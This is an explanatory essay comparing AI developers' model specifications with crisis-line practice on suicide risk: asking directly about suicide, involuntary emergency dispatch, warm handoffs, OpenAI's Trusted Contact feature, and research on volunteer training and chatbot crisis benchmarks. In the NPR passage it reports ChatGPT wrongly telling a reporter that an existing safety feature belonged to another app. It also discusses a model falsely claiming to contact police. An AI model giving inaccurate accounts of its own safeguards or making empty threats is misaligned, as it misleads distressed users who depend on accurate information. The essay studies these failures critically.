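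OpenAI took the same approach to other dangers. In one pair of examples, a model watching live video sees the user walk away from a lit stove. The model should stay silent, and a warning at that point counts as a violation. Once dark smoke rises from the pan, the model must warn the user. Waiting for a clear signal makes sense in a kitchen, where most unattended pans are harmless and the camera will show the smoke. A person with suicidal thoughts may give no such signal, so a crisis line does not wait for one.

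The two documents also have different fallbacks. When two root-level principles conflict, the 2025 Spec tells the model to default to inaction, whereas 988 Lifeline requires counselors to engage actively with every caller, especially those at risk. Doing nothing is usually the safe choice for a model that can delete files or send email. What inaction would mean is less clear in a conversation with a suicidal person, who may well take a refusal or an evasive reply as rejection.

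### What the paired examples teach

OpenAI labels most of its sample replies as compliant or as violations, sometimes with a brief comment on what went wrong. In one example, a user in the United States writes that they have let everyone down again and might actually kill themselves. In the compliant reply, the model says it is sorry, acknowledges how painful this must be, suggests that the user contact someone they trust, and gives the details of two crisis services.

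Three violations follow. In one, the model says it is not a therapist and gives a hotline number. In another, it tells the user there are many great things to live for. In the last, it says it is uncomfortable with the topic and proposes another. The hotline violation is the most instructive because the compliant reply also refers the user to a hotline. Unlike that reply, the violation does not respond to what the person has just said.

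Examples like these show where a boundary is, which is hard to do in a general rule. 988 Lifeline uses video role-plays for the same purpose. But whoever learns from an example also picks up whatever else is in it. In the compliant reply to this user, the model asks no questions, including whether the user has already done anything, which a 988 counselor would have to find out early in the conversation.

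Two other OpenAI examples have the same gap. In one, a user asks about suicide methods, and the model declines, gives crisis resources and offers to listen. In the other, a user who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary item that could also be used for self-harm. The model expresses concern and suggests a crisis line if the user feels at risk of self-harm. In both replies, the model responds to the possible danger with statements and offers, without asking about it. A model that learned from these replies would respond kindly and give the right crisis-line numbers, but it might never find out how much danger the person was in.

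OpenAI gives two reasons for writing defaults down. A model could in theory work out the right behavior from broad principles, but OpenAI considers this impractical in the middle of a conversation and thinks it would make models less predictable. Both reasons are stronger for a question that a model should ask in its first few replies.

### The October 2026 revision

The five values in the current Model Spec are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the model should understand what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

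The headings have changed more than the underlying structure. Working from a comparison of the old and new texts, Mowshowitz found the chain of command fundamentally the same and the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. Most rules are still defaults, but the principle of controlling and communicating the side effects of the model's actions has dropped from a root rule to a user-level one.

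The revision calls for more judgment. According to Newsroom America, a new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person intends. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not read too much into such context and should ask for clarification where needed.

All of this could help a distressed user. A question about medicine dosage means something different when the person asking it wrote about hopelessness an hour ago. OpenAI gives a similar reason for training ChatGPT to connect a request with earlier signs of distress. It also tries to keep ChatGPT from overreacting in ordinary conversations.

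The five values often conflict, as Mowshowitz points out, and they do not determine what to do when that happens. Suppose a user says that they feel suicidal and want to be left alone. Respect for the user's agency favors backing off, and care favors staying. The 988 Lifeline faces this conflict constantly and handles it by ordering the possible actions. Counselors try to collaborate first, look for the least invasive step that will keep the caller safe, and override the caller's wishes only when nothing else has worked. A developer could add a similar sequence to a specification without deciding which value matters more in general.

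### Anthropic's reliance on judgment

Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character, so Claude would ask about suicide because a caring and sensible person would do so in that conversation. The advantage is that Claude could ask a grieving widower and a sarcastic teenager quite differently, and could respond well to a situation that no rule's author had imagined.

A model can exercise good judgment only about what it has noticed. If Claude reads a message as ordinary complaining, it won't ask about suicide, however much it cares about the user. The compulsory question on a crisis line protects callers when well-meaning counselors make the same mistake.

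No developer could copy the rule as it stands. People who contact 988 are contacting a crisis service, but most people who open a general-purpose assistant want help with something like a spreadsheet, and asking them about suicide would be bizarre. An assistant needs some trigger for the question, and recognizing the trigger takes judgment. A developer can set the trigger low and remove discretion after that, so that once the model had seen a sign of serious distress, it would have to ask, even if it was confident that the user was fine.

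### Asking to help and asking to screen

On one reading, OpenAI's 2025 rules discouraged this kind of question. In the section on illicit behavior, OpenAI told models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-meter radius. The compliant reply gives the calculation and a safety note, since the user has shown no intention of building a bomb. Asking whether the user plans to build it is a violation.

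In the section on self-harm, by contrast, OpenAI told models to respond supportively to indirect signs of risk, such as a user's remark that everyone might be better off without them. OpenAI had updated the Spec partly so that models would pay closer attention to such signs. Neither section required models to ask directly about suicide. These points are based on the October 2025 wording, which may have changed since.

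The ban on questions about intent does not literally apply to suicide. It appears in a section on illicit behavior and covers only questions asked to decide whether to refuse or comply. But a model that has learned not to ask "Do you intend to build it?" might overgeneralize and also avoid asking "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", since both are blunt questions about what someone means to do.

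The answer to a screening question determines whether the user gets something they want. Someone with bad intentions therefore has every reason to deny them, and someone with good intentions may resent the suspicion. When a question is asked in order to help, the answer determines what support comes next, so a person in danger can gain by telling the truth.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. An answer is informative only if people at risk tend to answer differently from people who are not. The likelihood ratio measures this:

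*LR = P(answer | at risk) / P(answer | not at risk)*

The odds of risk after hearing the answer are the earlier odds multiplied by the answer's likelihood ratio, *LR*. In an invented example, one in ten users who show some sign of distress is suicidal, so the earlier odds are 1 to 9. When asked a caring question, 60% of the suicidal users say yes, as do 2% of the others. A yes then has an *LR* of 30 and raises the probability of risk from 10% to about 77%. A no has an *LR* of about 0.41 and lowers the probability to roughly 4%.

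Now suppose the user must say no to this personal question to get what they asked for. Perhaps 95% of the suicidal users would then say no, along with 99% of the others. The likelihood ratio for a no is 0.96, so the probability of risk falls only from 10% to 9.6%.

The example also shows that a user's denial of suicidal thoughts should not lead the model to provide information it was withholding. Some risk remains even when the denial sounds honest, and giving the information in return turns a caring question into a screening question. The model should use the context to decide how to handle the request, and ask about suicide separately, for the person's sake. With the user who has lost a job, it could hold back the shopping advice, say that it is worried and ask directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves.

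Even on a crisis line, a caller may deny having suicidal thoughts for fear that the 988 counselor will send the police. The rule that counselors use involuntary intervention only as a last resort protects callers' freedom, and it probably also makes honest answers more likely. Users of an AI assistant may have similar worries about losing access to the product or about who will read the conversation. A developer that wants truthful answers has to limit the negative consequences of answering yes and be open about what will happen afterward.

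There is a reasonable case for a model not asking about suicide. When a caller says yes, a 988 counselor can carry out an assessment and consult a supervisor. A model that asks, gets a yes and then repeats a hotline number has prompted a painful disclosure and done little with it. Expressing concern and giving the number straight away at least implies no more help than the model can provide.

This is mainly an argument for writing down the next step. The clinicians' protocol that Goel and colleagues tested was successful and included a direct question about safety. The experiment did not separate the effect of asking from that of the other instructions, but it shows that a direct question can be part of a protocol that works, at least for single replies.

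Asking a question can also make false alarms less disruptive. When a model wrongly flags a risk and responds with three paragraphs of crisis resources, the user has to read a reply that doesn't apply to them. A question lets them explain that they are only moving house and continue the conversation. That would serve OpenAI's aim of picking up warning signs without overreacting.

At the first sign of serious distress, a rule written like the 988 Lifeline's might require an AI assistant to find out within its next reply or two whether the person is thinking about suicide and whether they have already acted. The assistant could ask in whatever words suit the conversation. If the person has acted, it would turn at once to getting emergency help. If they report suicidal thoughts but have not acted, it would explore how immediate the danger is and who could be with them tonight. If they say no,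 it would keep listening and stay alert, but would not treat the answer as permission to provide anything it had withheld.

### Testing whether a model notices and asks

A written rule of this kind would still have to change what models do. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts to test whether models follow their own developers' specifications, covering those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers collected replies from 16 models and used models as automated graders to check each reply against the relevant statement in the specification. They found significant and consistent discrepancies between the specifications and the models' behavior.

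*SpecEval* mainly tested whether each developer is consistent with itself, using that developer's own models as graders. This is a sensible minimum, because a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own grader. But the test cannot reveal a gap in the specification. For example, a model that never asked about suicide could score perfectly against OpenAI's 2025 examples, since the compliant replies do not ask either.

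An outside standard can catch that. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), a test from the mental health company Spring Health, uses one AI model to play users with different levels of suicide risk and another to grade the chatbot's replies. Clinicians helped write the scoring guide, which scores detecting a possible risk separately from asking about it. OpenAI's sample reply to the user who had lost a job would presumably score well on detection, because the model picks up an indirect sign, but poorly on asking.

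Separate scores also help a developer decide what to fix. A model that misses the signs needs better training in recognizing them, and a stricter rule about asking would help little. If a model recognizes the signs but only offers a phone number, the specification may be at fault, and the developer should check its examples first.

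## When to involve someone else, with or without consent

Counselors on the 988 Lifeline send emergency services on roughly 2% of calls, according to *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that administers the network. The rules for these calls determine when a counselor may override a caller's wishes. They also affect many other people, because those who fear being overridden may hide how they feel or never call.

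### Defining an emergency

The 988 Lifeline considers a caller to be at imminent risk only if the counselor believes the caller is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless someone acts. This definition depends mainly on time, so someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years, even strong ones, is not automatically at imminent risk.

An attempt is in progress if the caller has already acted with the intent to die or done something that could kill them. Some cases are less clear, such as when a caller has gone somewhere dangerous but is still unhurt. Talking may reduce the danger in these cases, so the counselor must try it before sending anyone.

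An emergency service intervention means asking for first responders, such as police officers, firefighters or ambulance crews. It is voluntary if the caller requested or freely agreed to it, and involuntary if the caller has not agreed or is medically unable to agree. Statistics on involuntary interventions therefore combine callers who have lost consciousness with callers who clearly refused, although few people would object to sending an ambulance to the first group.

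Mobile crisis teams, which bring mental health workers to the caller, do not count as first responders, so a team's visit against someone's wishes does not meet the definition of an involuntary emergency intervention. The person may still find it just as unwelcome.

### From engagement to dispatch

Once a counselor has identified imminent risk or an attempt in progress, the 988 Lifeline requires the counselor to encourage the caller to help secure their own safety. The counselor then looks for the least invasive, most collaborative step that can still keep the caller safe, such as having a friend come over for the night or having the caller agree to go to a hospital with a relative.

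Counselors may send first responders without the caller's consent only as a last resort. This means that an attempt is already in progress, or that the caller remains unwilling or unable to act after the counselor has tried to calm the situation and agree on something less invasive. In either case, the counselor must request the dispatch, even if they would rather respect the caller's refusal. Ideally, a supervisor approves the request.

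The least invasive option also depends on where the caller lives. A counselor cannot offer a mobile crisis team in a county that has none, and the next option may be the police. Centers must find out in advance what alternatives exist locally, teach counselors how to reach them, and seek formal agreements with any mobile crisis teams. Where no alternative exists, the center must document how it is trying to get one.

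After a dispatch, centers must confirm that emergency services reached the caller. The counselor can stay on the line until they arrive, or check later with the 911 center, the hospital or the caller. If nobody made contact, the center might call the person again, ask a friend to check on them, or give the address to a mobile crisis team. If the center can't confirm contact, it must record its efforts.

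Some callers are worried about a friend or relative. The counselor then tries to reach the person at risk directly, for instance through a three-way call. Otherwise the caller may be able to stay with that person until a professional can see them.

### How often counselors send help

Drapeau compiles several sets of figures from the network, the latest ending in September 2023. The two right-hand columns give dispatches as a percentage of calls at imminent risk.

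| Centers and period | Calls answered | Calls with any dispatch | Voluntary | Involuntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centers that began reporting for a stipend, October 2019 to September 2023 | 1,968,317 | 2.0% | 25.3% | 24.8% |
| National backup centers, June 2019 to September 2023 | 1,155,584 | 1.7% | 26.7% | 19.2% |
| 163 centers, April to September 2021 | 557,567 | 1.6% | 26.4% | 25.8% |

The often-cited 2% figure includes dispatches that callers wanted. In the largest data set, centers recorded 16,402 involuntary dispatches, or about 8 per 1,000 calls. In another 5,578 cases, responders could not find the person, and the records do not show whether the person had agreed to the dispatch. Counting these cases as involuntary would raise the involuntary rate to about 11 per 1,000.

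These percentages are less reliable than they look. Centers chose whether to report, and the number of centers in the first group fell from 92 to 20 over the period. Centers also counted dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so some dispatches may not have come from the calls they are compared with.

In a 2007 sample, one center sent emergency services for 0.5% of calls and another for 8.5%. Their callers may have differed, but a gap that wide suggests that a caller's chance of having emergency services sent depended partly on which center answered.

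Earlier US crisis lines had the opposite problem of sending help too rarely. When Mishara and colleagues monitored calls in 2003 and 2004, they identified 33 suicide attempts in progress, and counselors sent emergency services in only six. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counselor took no emergency action. Drapeau traces the Lifeline's guidelines on imminent risk to this under-response. By 2012, counselors at eight Lifeline centers reported that emergency services went out in about three quarters of attempts in progress. The guidelines may explain some of that increase, but so may the switch from outside monitoring to counselors' own reports.

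Critics think the 2% figure is too low. Leigh, Latty and colleagues, in *The Problem with 988*, cite a 2022 survey of US states in which an average of 3.6% of crisis-line calls led to police being sent. But the survey also covered lines outside the 988 network, and the median state reported 2.0%, so it is weak evidence that the Lifeline undercounts. It does confirm that practice varies widely, since one state reported 17.3%.

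### When a caller refuses help

Suppose a caller is lucid, says they will kill themselves tonight and refuses every offer of help. A 988 counselor who can't change the caller's mind must eventually send someone. A volunteer at a Befrienders Worldwide center would stay with the caller and keep listening, because the organization extends self-determination even to the decision to die, where local law allows it.

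The two approaches lead to the same action if the caller passes out, because Befrienders' exception for callers who appear unable to make rational decisions then clearly applies. The exception is harder to apply to a caller who is awake. A volunteer who believes that wanting to die is irrational could use it to justify the same dispatch that a 988 counselor would make. The Nightlines avoid this problem by banning judgments of mental capacity.

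Self-determination also makes confidentiality easier to promise. A volunteer who will not act against a lucid caller's wishes can say so at the start, so the caller can speak freely. A 988 counselor cannot honestly promise this. Leigh and colleagues complain that the Lifeline still advertises itself as private and confidential without mentioning that it may send the police. They want counselors to disclose this at the start of every conversation, which would be more honest but would probably make some callers more guarded.

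### The argument over involuntary dispatch

The case for sending help without consent depends on whether counselors can recognize who is about to die, whether the wish to die often passes, whether a visit from first responders does the caller more good than harm, and whether the policy avoids driving away too many other people. Leigh and colleagues reject involuntary dispatch altogether. Their report received funding from two universities, the advocacy group Interrupting Criminalization, and Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line run by trans people.

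They dispute the first claim by arguing that nobody can predict suicide reliably. They cite a review of 50 years of research in which professionals' risk assessments did no better than chance. Drapeau concedes part of this, acknowledging that counselors may judge the same caller differently and that researchers have not tested whether the Lifeline's criteria of desire, intent and capability predict what a caller will do in the next few hours. He also quotes the view that predictions of imminent suicide are "illusory", because a person's risk can change from minute to minute.

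This is a good objection to dispatch based on imminent risk, but a poor one when an attempt is in progress, because the counselor no longer has to predict whether the caller will act. Someone persuaded by it could still support involuntary dispatch for callers who have already acted.

The rapid changes in risk also support the claim that the wish to die often passes. If a caller's intent can fade within hours, someone who refuses help tonight may be grateful for it next week, if they survive. But the eight callers who changed their minds during an attempt did so while talking to a counselor, so their cases also support the critics' preference for continuing the conversation.

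Leigh and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had used crisis lines. Those who had received an emergency response described police violence, forced medication, involuntary hospitalization, and physical and sexual assault. Some described losing jobs or having stronger suicidal thoughts afterward. The interviews show that such harms happen but not how often, because the researchers selected interviewees for diversity and only some had received an emergency response.

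The benefits are no better documented. Leigh and colleagues found little or no research showing that the benefits outweigh the harms. They asked the federal agency that oversees 988 for data in 2022 and 2023, and in July 2024 it sent partial answers that included nothing on emergency interventions.

The researchers also surveyed 210 people who had been through a mental health crisis in the previous five years. Seventy-five said they were unlikely to contact a crisis line in future, and 66 of those said one reason was that they didn't want to deal with emergency responders, including police. Interviewees also described being careful about what they disclosed during calls. One said they always began by denying they were a danger to themselves, even when actively suicidal, "so they don't call the cops."

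The survey can't show how common this fear is among callers. After fraudulent responses spoiled the first round (the team removed 171 and kept 124), the researchers recruited through their own networks. They also set quotas requiring that at least half the sample be people of color and at least half have sought help from a crisis line. About half turned out to be trans. These groups have particular reasons to fear the police, so their answers matter, but they don't represent the country.

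A larger poll suggests the worry is widespread. In April 2023, Pew Charitable Trusts and Ipsos asked 5,052 US adults about using 988. Drapeau reports that 41% were concerned it would lead to a visit from law enforcement, and 40% that they would have to go to a hospital. The poll did not measure how many people had decided against calling.

An invented example shows how much that number matters. Suppose 8 in every 1,000 calls end in an involuntary dispatch, and each dispatch lowers the caller's chance of dying by five percentage points. The policy prevents 0.4 deaths per 1,000 calls. Suppose it also deters 100 people for every 1,000 who call. If going without the call raises each of those people's chance of dying by 0.4 percentage points, the policy causes as many deaths as it prevents. Researchers would need to measure both effects to settle the argument.

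Drapeau's paper predates *The Problem with 988* but contains the Lifeline's main answers to it: dispatch is rare, counselors use it only as a last resort, and the earlier practice left people without help during suicide attempts. Drapeau also calls for standardized data, a more precise definition of imminent risk and a clear threshold for in-person help, and prefers mobile crisis teams to emergency services.

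The Lifeline's argument that involuntary dispatch is rare is weakest for the callers at greatest risk. It is uncommon across all calls, but centers reported roughly one for every four or five callers whom counselors judged to be at imminent risk. A severely suicidal person's worry about the police is therefore realistic. The Lifeline's argument about attempts in progress is stronger, because doing nothing can be fatal and the counselor has the least to guess.

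### When an assistant gives a number

A deployed assistant has fewer options than a counselor. It can suggest a crisis line or emergency services. A product with the right features could also connect the user directly to a helper, message someone the user trusts, or have a human review the conversation. Giving a phone number is the easiest of these options, but two recent studies cast doubt on how much it achieves.

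Chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources, according to research reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 9, 2026). The research was probably *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale AI. *DistressBench* tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations, with user messages written by clinicians and crisis counselors. For each conversation, a clinician revised and approved a list of things a good reply should do, and three AI judges checked each model's final reply against that list.

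Models fully recognized the crisis in 36,337 of the scored conversations. In 35.3% of these, the reply still missed at least one resource step the clinician had specified, such as a particular crisis service. The strongest model missed a step in 15.9% of the crises it recognized, and the weakest in 69.6%.

When the researchers examined 200 conversations in which the model had missed a step, they found that 94.5% still contained some route to a human. Most failed because the guidance was incomplete or generic. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, the model had suggested a route earlier but left it out of the final reply, which was the only one that counted.

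In the 988 sequence, a counselor's response escalates as danger increases. The models met the clinicians' criteria about equally well whether the user was thinking about suicide, planning it or already acting, with overall scores ranging only from 70.0% to 71.9% across the stages. Because each conversation had its own list of criteria, these scores don't prove that the models gave the same replies at every stage. The median model met only 46% of the criteria for de-escalation, compared with 94.5% of those for avoiding harmful content.

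The scores are a limited measure of good care. Longer replies tended to score higher, the resource criteria were written around US services, and models' scores correlated only weakly with clinicians' overall judgment of their replies. When the researchers showed models a reply that met a criterion they had missed, the models often defended the omission. That may be an error or a real disagreement about when a referral helps.

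Users' accounts give some reason to take the disagreement seriously. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. Afterward, 60% took a step the researchers considered positive: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One respondent, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", eventually went to sleep.

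These people had already chosen AI over other kinds of help, many because they feared being judged or burdening someone. The researchers recruited them through the website and newsletter of the nonprofit Mental Health America and relied on their memories rather than transcripts. Only four described being actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot. The study therefore offers little evidence about people at imminent risk, for whom a crisis number may still be the fastest way to reach help.

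*DistressBench* rewards a model for naming the right service, but Ajmani and colleagues found no evidence that users then called it. Several of the 16 mental health experts they interviewed suggested smaller steps, such as asking whether the user has someone to turn to tomorrow or helping them practice what to say. Crisis-line counselors similarly look for the least invasive step. A model could give the number and then ask what would make it hard to call.

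### Warm handoffs

In a warm handoff, the first helper connects a person directly to the next one and stays involved until the next one has taken over. Distress Centre transfers people to its team of professionals this way, and a 988 counselor can do the same by setting up a three-way call. This makes the next helper easier to reach, and a busy line or a loss of nerve is less likely to end the contact.

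An assistant could offer something similar by opening a chat with a crisis line inside the app and, if the user agrees, passing on a short summary so they don't have to start again. This is an inference from crisis-line practice. A chat handoff might suit the people in Ajmani and colleagues' study who found typing to a chatbot easier than approaching a human, because they could keep typing.

The user would have to know exactly what they were agreeing to. A chatbot conversation can contain months of private detail, and the service they are connected to may have its own duty to send emergency help. An offer to "connect you with someone" would leave out both facts.

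### Trusted contacts

A user can also consent before a crisis begins. The review form in the 988 guide prompts counselors to ask about a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which someone states, while well, how they want to be treated in a crisis. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature uses a similar idea for a smaller step. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that the feature was coming, and the company launched it in May.

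An adult user chooses one contact, who must accept the invitation within a week, according to SecurityBrief Asia. If OpenAI's automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact directly and suggests ways to begin. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send an alert. The alert contains the general reason and a request to check in, but none of the conversation.

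Either the user or the trusted contact can end the arrangement at any time. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* states that the feature is not an emergency service. OpenAI aims to complete the human review in under an hour, but an hour would be far too long during a suicide attempt, so the model still has to urge a user in immediate danger to call for help.

Warning the user first is close to good crisis-line practice because it leaves them a chance to act for themselves. It also gives a user who has changed their mind time to remove the contact. Allowing this respects self-determination, but the feature may then fail for someone who has become determined to die.

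NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found in September that the feature protects only people who know about it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it during sign-up. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app and acknowledged the feature only after the reporter corrected it.

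OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it when someone typing seems suicidal and very distressed. The company reported good adoption but gave no numbers. An advance arrangement is much less useful if the user first hears of it in a crisis. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before any emergency.

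People with experience of suicidal thoughts had asked for something like this in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted it would reach people who have never told anyone, since they often believe they are a burden. Ajmani and colleagues' respondents also gave fear of being a burden as one of their main reasons for choosing AI. The 29-year-old woman in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) had confided in the chatbot but not in her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Even a well-advertised feature might not have persuaded her to name one of them.

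The chosen contact may also be the wrong person to alert. Conflict with someone close set off 40% of the crises in Ajmani and colleagues' study, and one respondent's only support was the boyfriend with whom she was having problems. A partner chosen while the relationship was going well could receive an alert during a breakup. OpenAI could reduce this risk by asking users from time to time whether they still want the same contact, and by having ChatGPT check before an alert whether that person is part of the problem.

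Adults choose whether to use Trusted Contact. Teenagers have less say, since parents who use ChatGPT's parental controls also receive safety notifications about their teens.

### Human reviewers and the police

Sending a conversation to human reviewers is less visible to the user than any of these steps. In Trusted Contact, reviewers can stop a mistaken alert before it reaches a friend, which matters because even a rare error can affect many people in a product this large. But the reviewer is a stranger reading something the user may have told nobody else. Users who agreed to Trusted Contact had some warning of this. A developer that also reviews other users' conversations would need to explain that separately.

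Contacting the police is a further step, and OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec labels it "overstepping" for a model to say it is doing so. The claim is also false unless the model can contact them. Even a false claim could have the effect that critics of 988 describe, because a frightened user may close the app or deny everything they have just said.

A ban on such claims leaves open what the company itself may do. ChatGPT can truthfully tell a user with a trusted contact that the contact may hear from OpenAI, because OpenAI has a system that sends the alert. With other users, the same sentence would be an empty threat. The model therefore needs accurate information about which safeguards are active for each user. In NPR's test, ChatGPT lacked even the information that the feature existed.

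## How volunteers are trained, and whether it works

Before taking contacts alone, a volunteer has to learn the limits of the role, which questions to ask and when to involve someone else. Crisis lines teach this over weeks or months, with a lot of practice. Researchers who listened in on calls found that responders still left out important steps.

### From application to first shift

Applicants to Samaritans must be at least 18, pass an interview and have a criminal record check, although a record does not automatically rule anyone out. Samaritans wants people who can accept others without judging them and be honest about the limits of its support, even with a caller who wants more. Serving police officers can't be listening volunteers because their duty to report crimes might conflict with the charity's policies.

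Training takes 5 to 10 sessions, and a volunteer is typically ready to start after a few months. Toward the end, each trainee gets a mentor, an experienced volunteer who stays with them during their first few shifts and gives feedback.

Student Nightlines design their own courses, but for accreditation the Nightline Association requires at least two days of training, which is probably less than the 20 hours that WHO gives as the usual minimum. The course must cover silent, abusive and suicidal calls and include realistic role-plays. The association recommends that role-play partners not see each other, as on a real call.

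A trainer might first take a practice call at normal speed, then take another and pause around each response to explain it. The trainee then takes a call, and the trainer gives feedback. Trainers should point to specific words or actions and say whether each fault is dangerous, harmful, suboptimal or just a matter of style. Without that ranking, a trainee who missed a sign of danger and also sounded stiff might focus on the stiffness.

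Under the Nightline Association's guide, trainers agree on their own pass mark, and training directors sit in on sessions to check that they apply it consistently. The association favors assessing role-plays throughout the course because a single assessment at the end may produce less consistent volunteers. New volunteers may then serve a probationary period or take their first calls under direct supervision.

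At Distress Centre in Calgary, the coach in a role-play also plays the coordinator whom responders consult during difficult calls, so trainees practice asking for help. They then work coaching shifts on the real lines with an experienced volunteer beside them. Many responders say they learned the most during these shifts. The center tells trainees that coaches are not there to judge or grade them, but coaches must make sure trainees are good enough to work alone. Trainees who realize this may be less willing to admit what they find difficult.

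### What researchers heard on the calls

The best-known evidence on responders' conduct comes from silent monitoring, or listening to live calls without taking part. Brian Mishara and colleagues monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centers in the US 1-800-SUICIDE network for *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007). They rated responders' behavior against models of good practice drawn from earlier research and surveys of crisis centers. The centers varied greatly in quality, and responders did not assess suicide risk systematically.

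The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Background Paper NSPL Risk Assessment Standards* reports more detailed results for 1,431 calls. Responders did not ask 723 of these callers about suicidal thoughts. Suicidal thoughts came up in 474 calls, and in 46% of those the responder did not ask about means. In 159 calls, the responder knew that the caller was considering suicide and had decided how. Responders asked only 30 of those callers whether an attempt was already in progress.

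A newspaper article by Christopher Shea, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Suicide help lines* (2007), reports that some crisis-line responders left 72 callers on hold until they hung up, screamed at or were rude to 76, and told four that they might as well kill themselves. A summary of Shea's article reposted by Baxter adds that 15.5% of calls fell below minimum standards.

Callers who changed during a call mostly improved. By the end, 52.3% were less confused, 48.7% less helpless and 40% more hopeful. Mishara thought trainers could teach the style associated with the best results, which was mostly empathy with some problem-solving.

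These calls took place before the network had common standards for assessing risk, so a responder who did not ask about suicide may not have broken any rule. The omissions still matter because, as Joiner (2007) argues, crisis lines can reach people moments or hours before a fateful decision but lose much of that advantage if staff are reluctant to ask.

### Two attempts to improve training

In *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training*, Gould, Cross and colleagues (2013) tested whether more training would help. The training, known as ASIST, is a two-day workshop on recognizing and helping people at risk of suicide. Centers in the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline received it at different, randomly assigned times, so the researchers could compare trained counselors with others still waiting for it. They analyzed 1,507 monitored calls from 1,410 suicidal callers to 17 centers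 in 2008 and 2009.

Callers who spoke to ASIST-trained counselors were significantly more likely to end the call less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful. But the training did not change several counselor behaviors that one would expect to explain this. *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center, reports that trained counselors were no more likely to show empathy, build rapport or let callers talk about their feelings, and that they did not assess risk more thoroughly.

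The Lifeline had adopted written standards for risk assessment in 2007, but both trained and untrained counselors still too often failed to ask about things like current plans and past attempts. Publishing the standards had not been enough, though some centers may still have been putting them into practice.

A Dutch study had almost the opposite result. Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022), in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, studied a mix of professional, intern and volunteer counselors at 113 Suicide Prevention. All had already taken a 32-hour workshop and received supervision every two to four weeks. They then had about seven hours of workshops in motivational interviewing, a method that draws out a person's own reasons for change, with optional weekly coaching and feedback on at least one chat.

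The counselors learned the techniques. Most of what they wrote was consistent with the method, though they did not get visitors to talk enough about change. Visitors felt better after a chat whether it took place before or after the new training, and the difference between the two periods was negligible (0.03 on seven-point questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.30). The study was not randomized, and it included only 756 of the 14,419 visitors who used the helpline during the study period.

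ASIST improved how callers felt, though several basic skills showed little visible change. The Dutch training changed technique but did not help visitors more, so a service that measured only technique would have preferred the wrong course. Technique also needs measuring, because ASIST-trained counselors still skipped parts of the risk assessment, and callers' feelings alone would not have revealed this.

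### Qualifications and experience

Some helplines require professional degrees to address concerns about quality. Mishara and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of the Effects of Telephone Suicide Prevention Help*, found little reason to do so. They reanalyzed the 1,431 US calls, comparing centers staffed by volunteers with centers staffed by paid professionals. The volunteer centers assessed risk more often, showed more empathy and had better outcomes. However, they made this comparison after the fact, and the centers may have differed in other ways.

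In a second comparison, the researchers monitored 1,206 calls to five centers in Quebec, answered by 90 volunteers and 39 paid staff. Paid staff there did not need an advanced degree, and outcomes did not differ significantly between the two groups. Experience mattered more than whether responders were paid. According to *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, suicide risk rose during 5.4% of calls with responders who had more than 140 hours of call experience, compared with 12.2% for less experienced responders. A volunteer who works one four-hour shift a week needs 35 weeks to reach 140 hours.

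Experience may not explain the whole difference, because people who are bad at the work may leave before they reach 140 hours. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, partly addressed this problem by following the same counselors over time. They worked with Crisis Text Line, a US service that assigns people to its volunteer counselors at random, so no counselor consistently gets easier conversations than others working at the same time.

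The team compared the first 50 and latest 50 conversations of counselors who had completed at least 125. A language model scored how well each conversation ended, from 1 to 5. Low scores included conversations that the texter had abandoned, and high scores meant that the texter seemed calmer and felt supported. The model's scores agreed with human judgments 94% of the time. The improvement of a counselor *c* was the difference between the two averages:

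*Δ(c) = s(late) − s(early)*

Counselors improved on average, but 36% did not. If experience had no effect, roughly half of counselors would have a lower average later on by chance. Some of the 36% probably did get better but had a run of harder conversations, and some who seemed to improve were just lucky, so the figure does not identify a fixed group who cannot learn.

Nguyen and colleagues also wanted to know whether early behavior could show who would improve. In each conversation that ended badly, they looked for the counselor's reply after which a forecasting model's prediction worsened most:

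*RD = P(texter abandons the chat | messages up to the answer to the reply) − P(texter abandons the chat | messages before the reply)*

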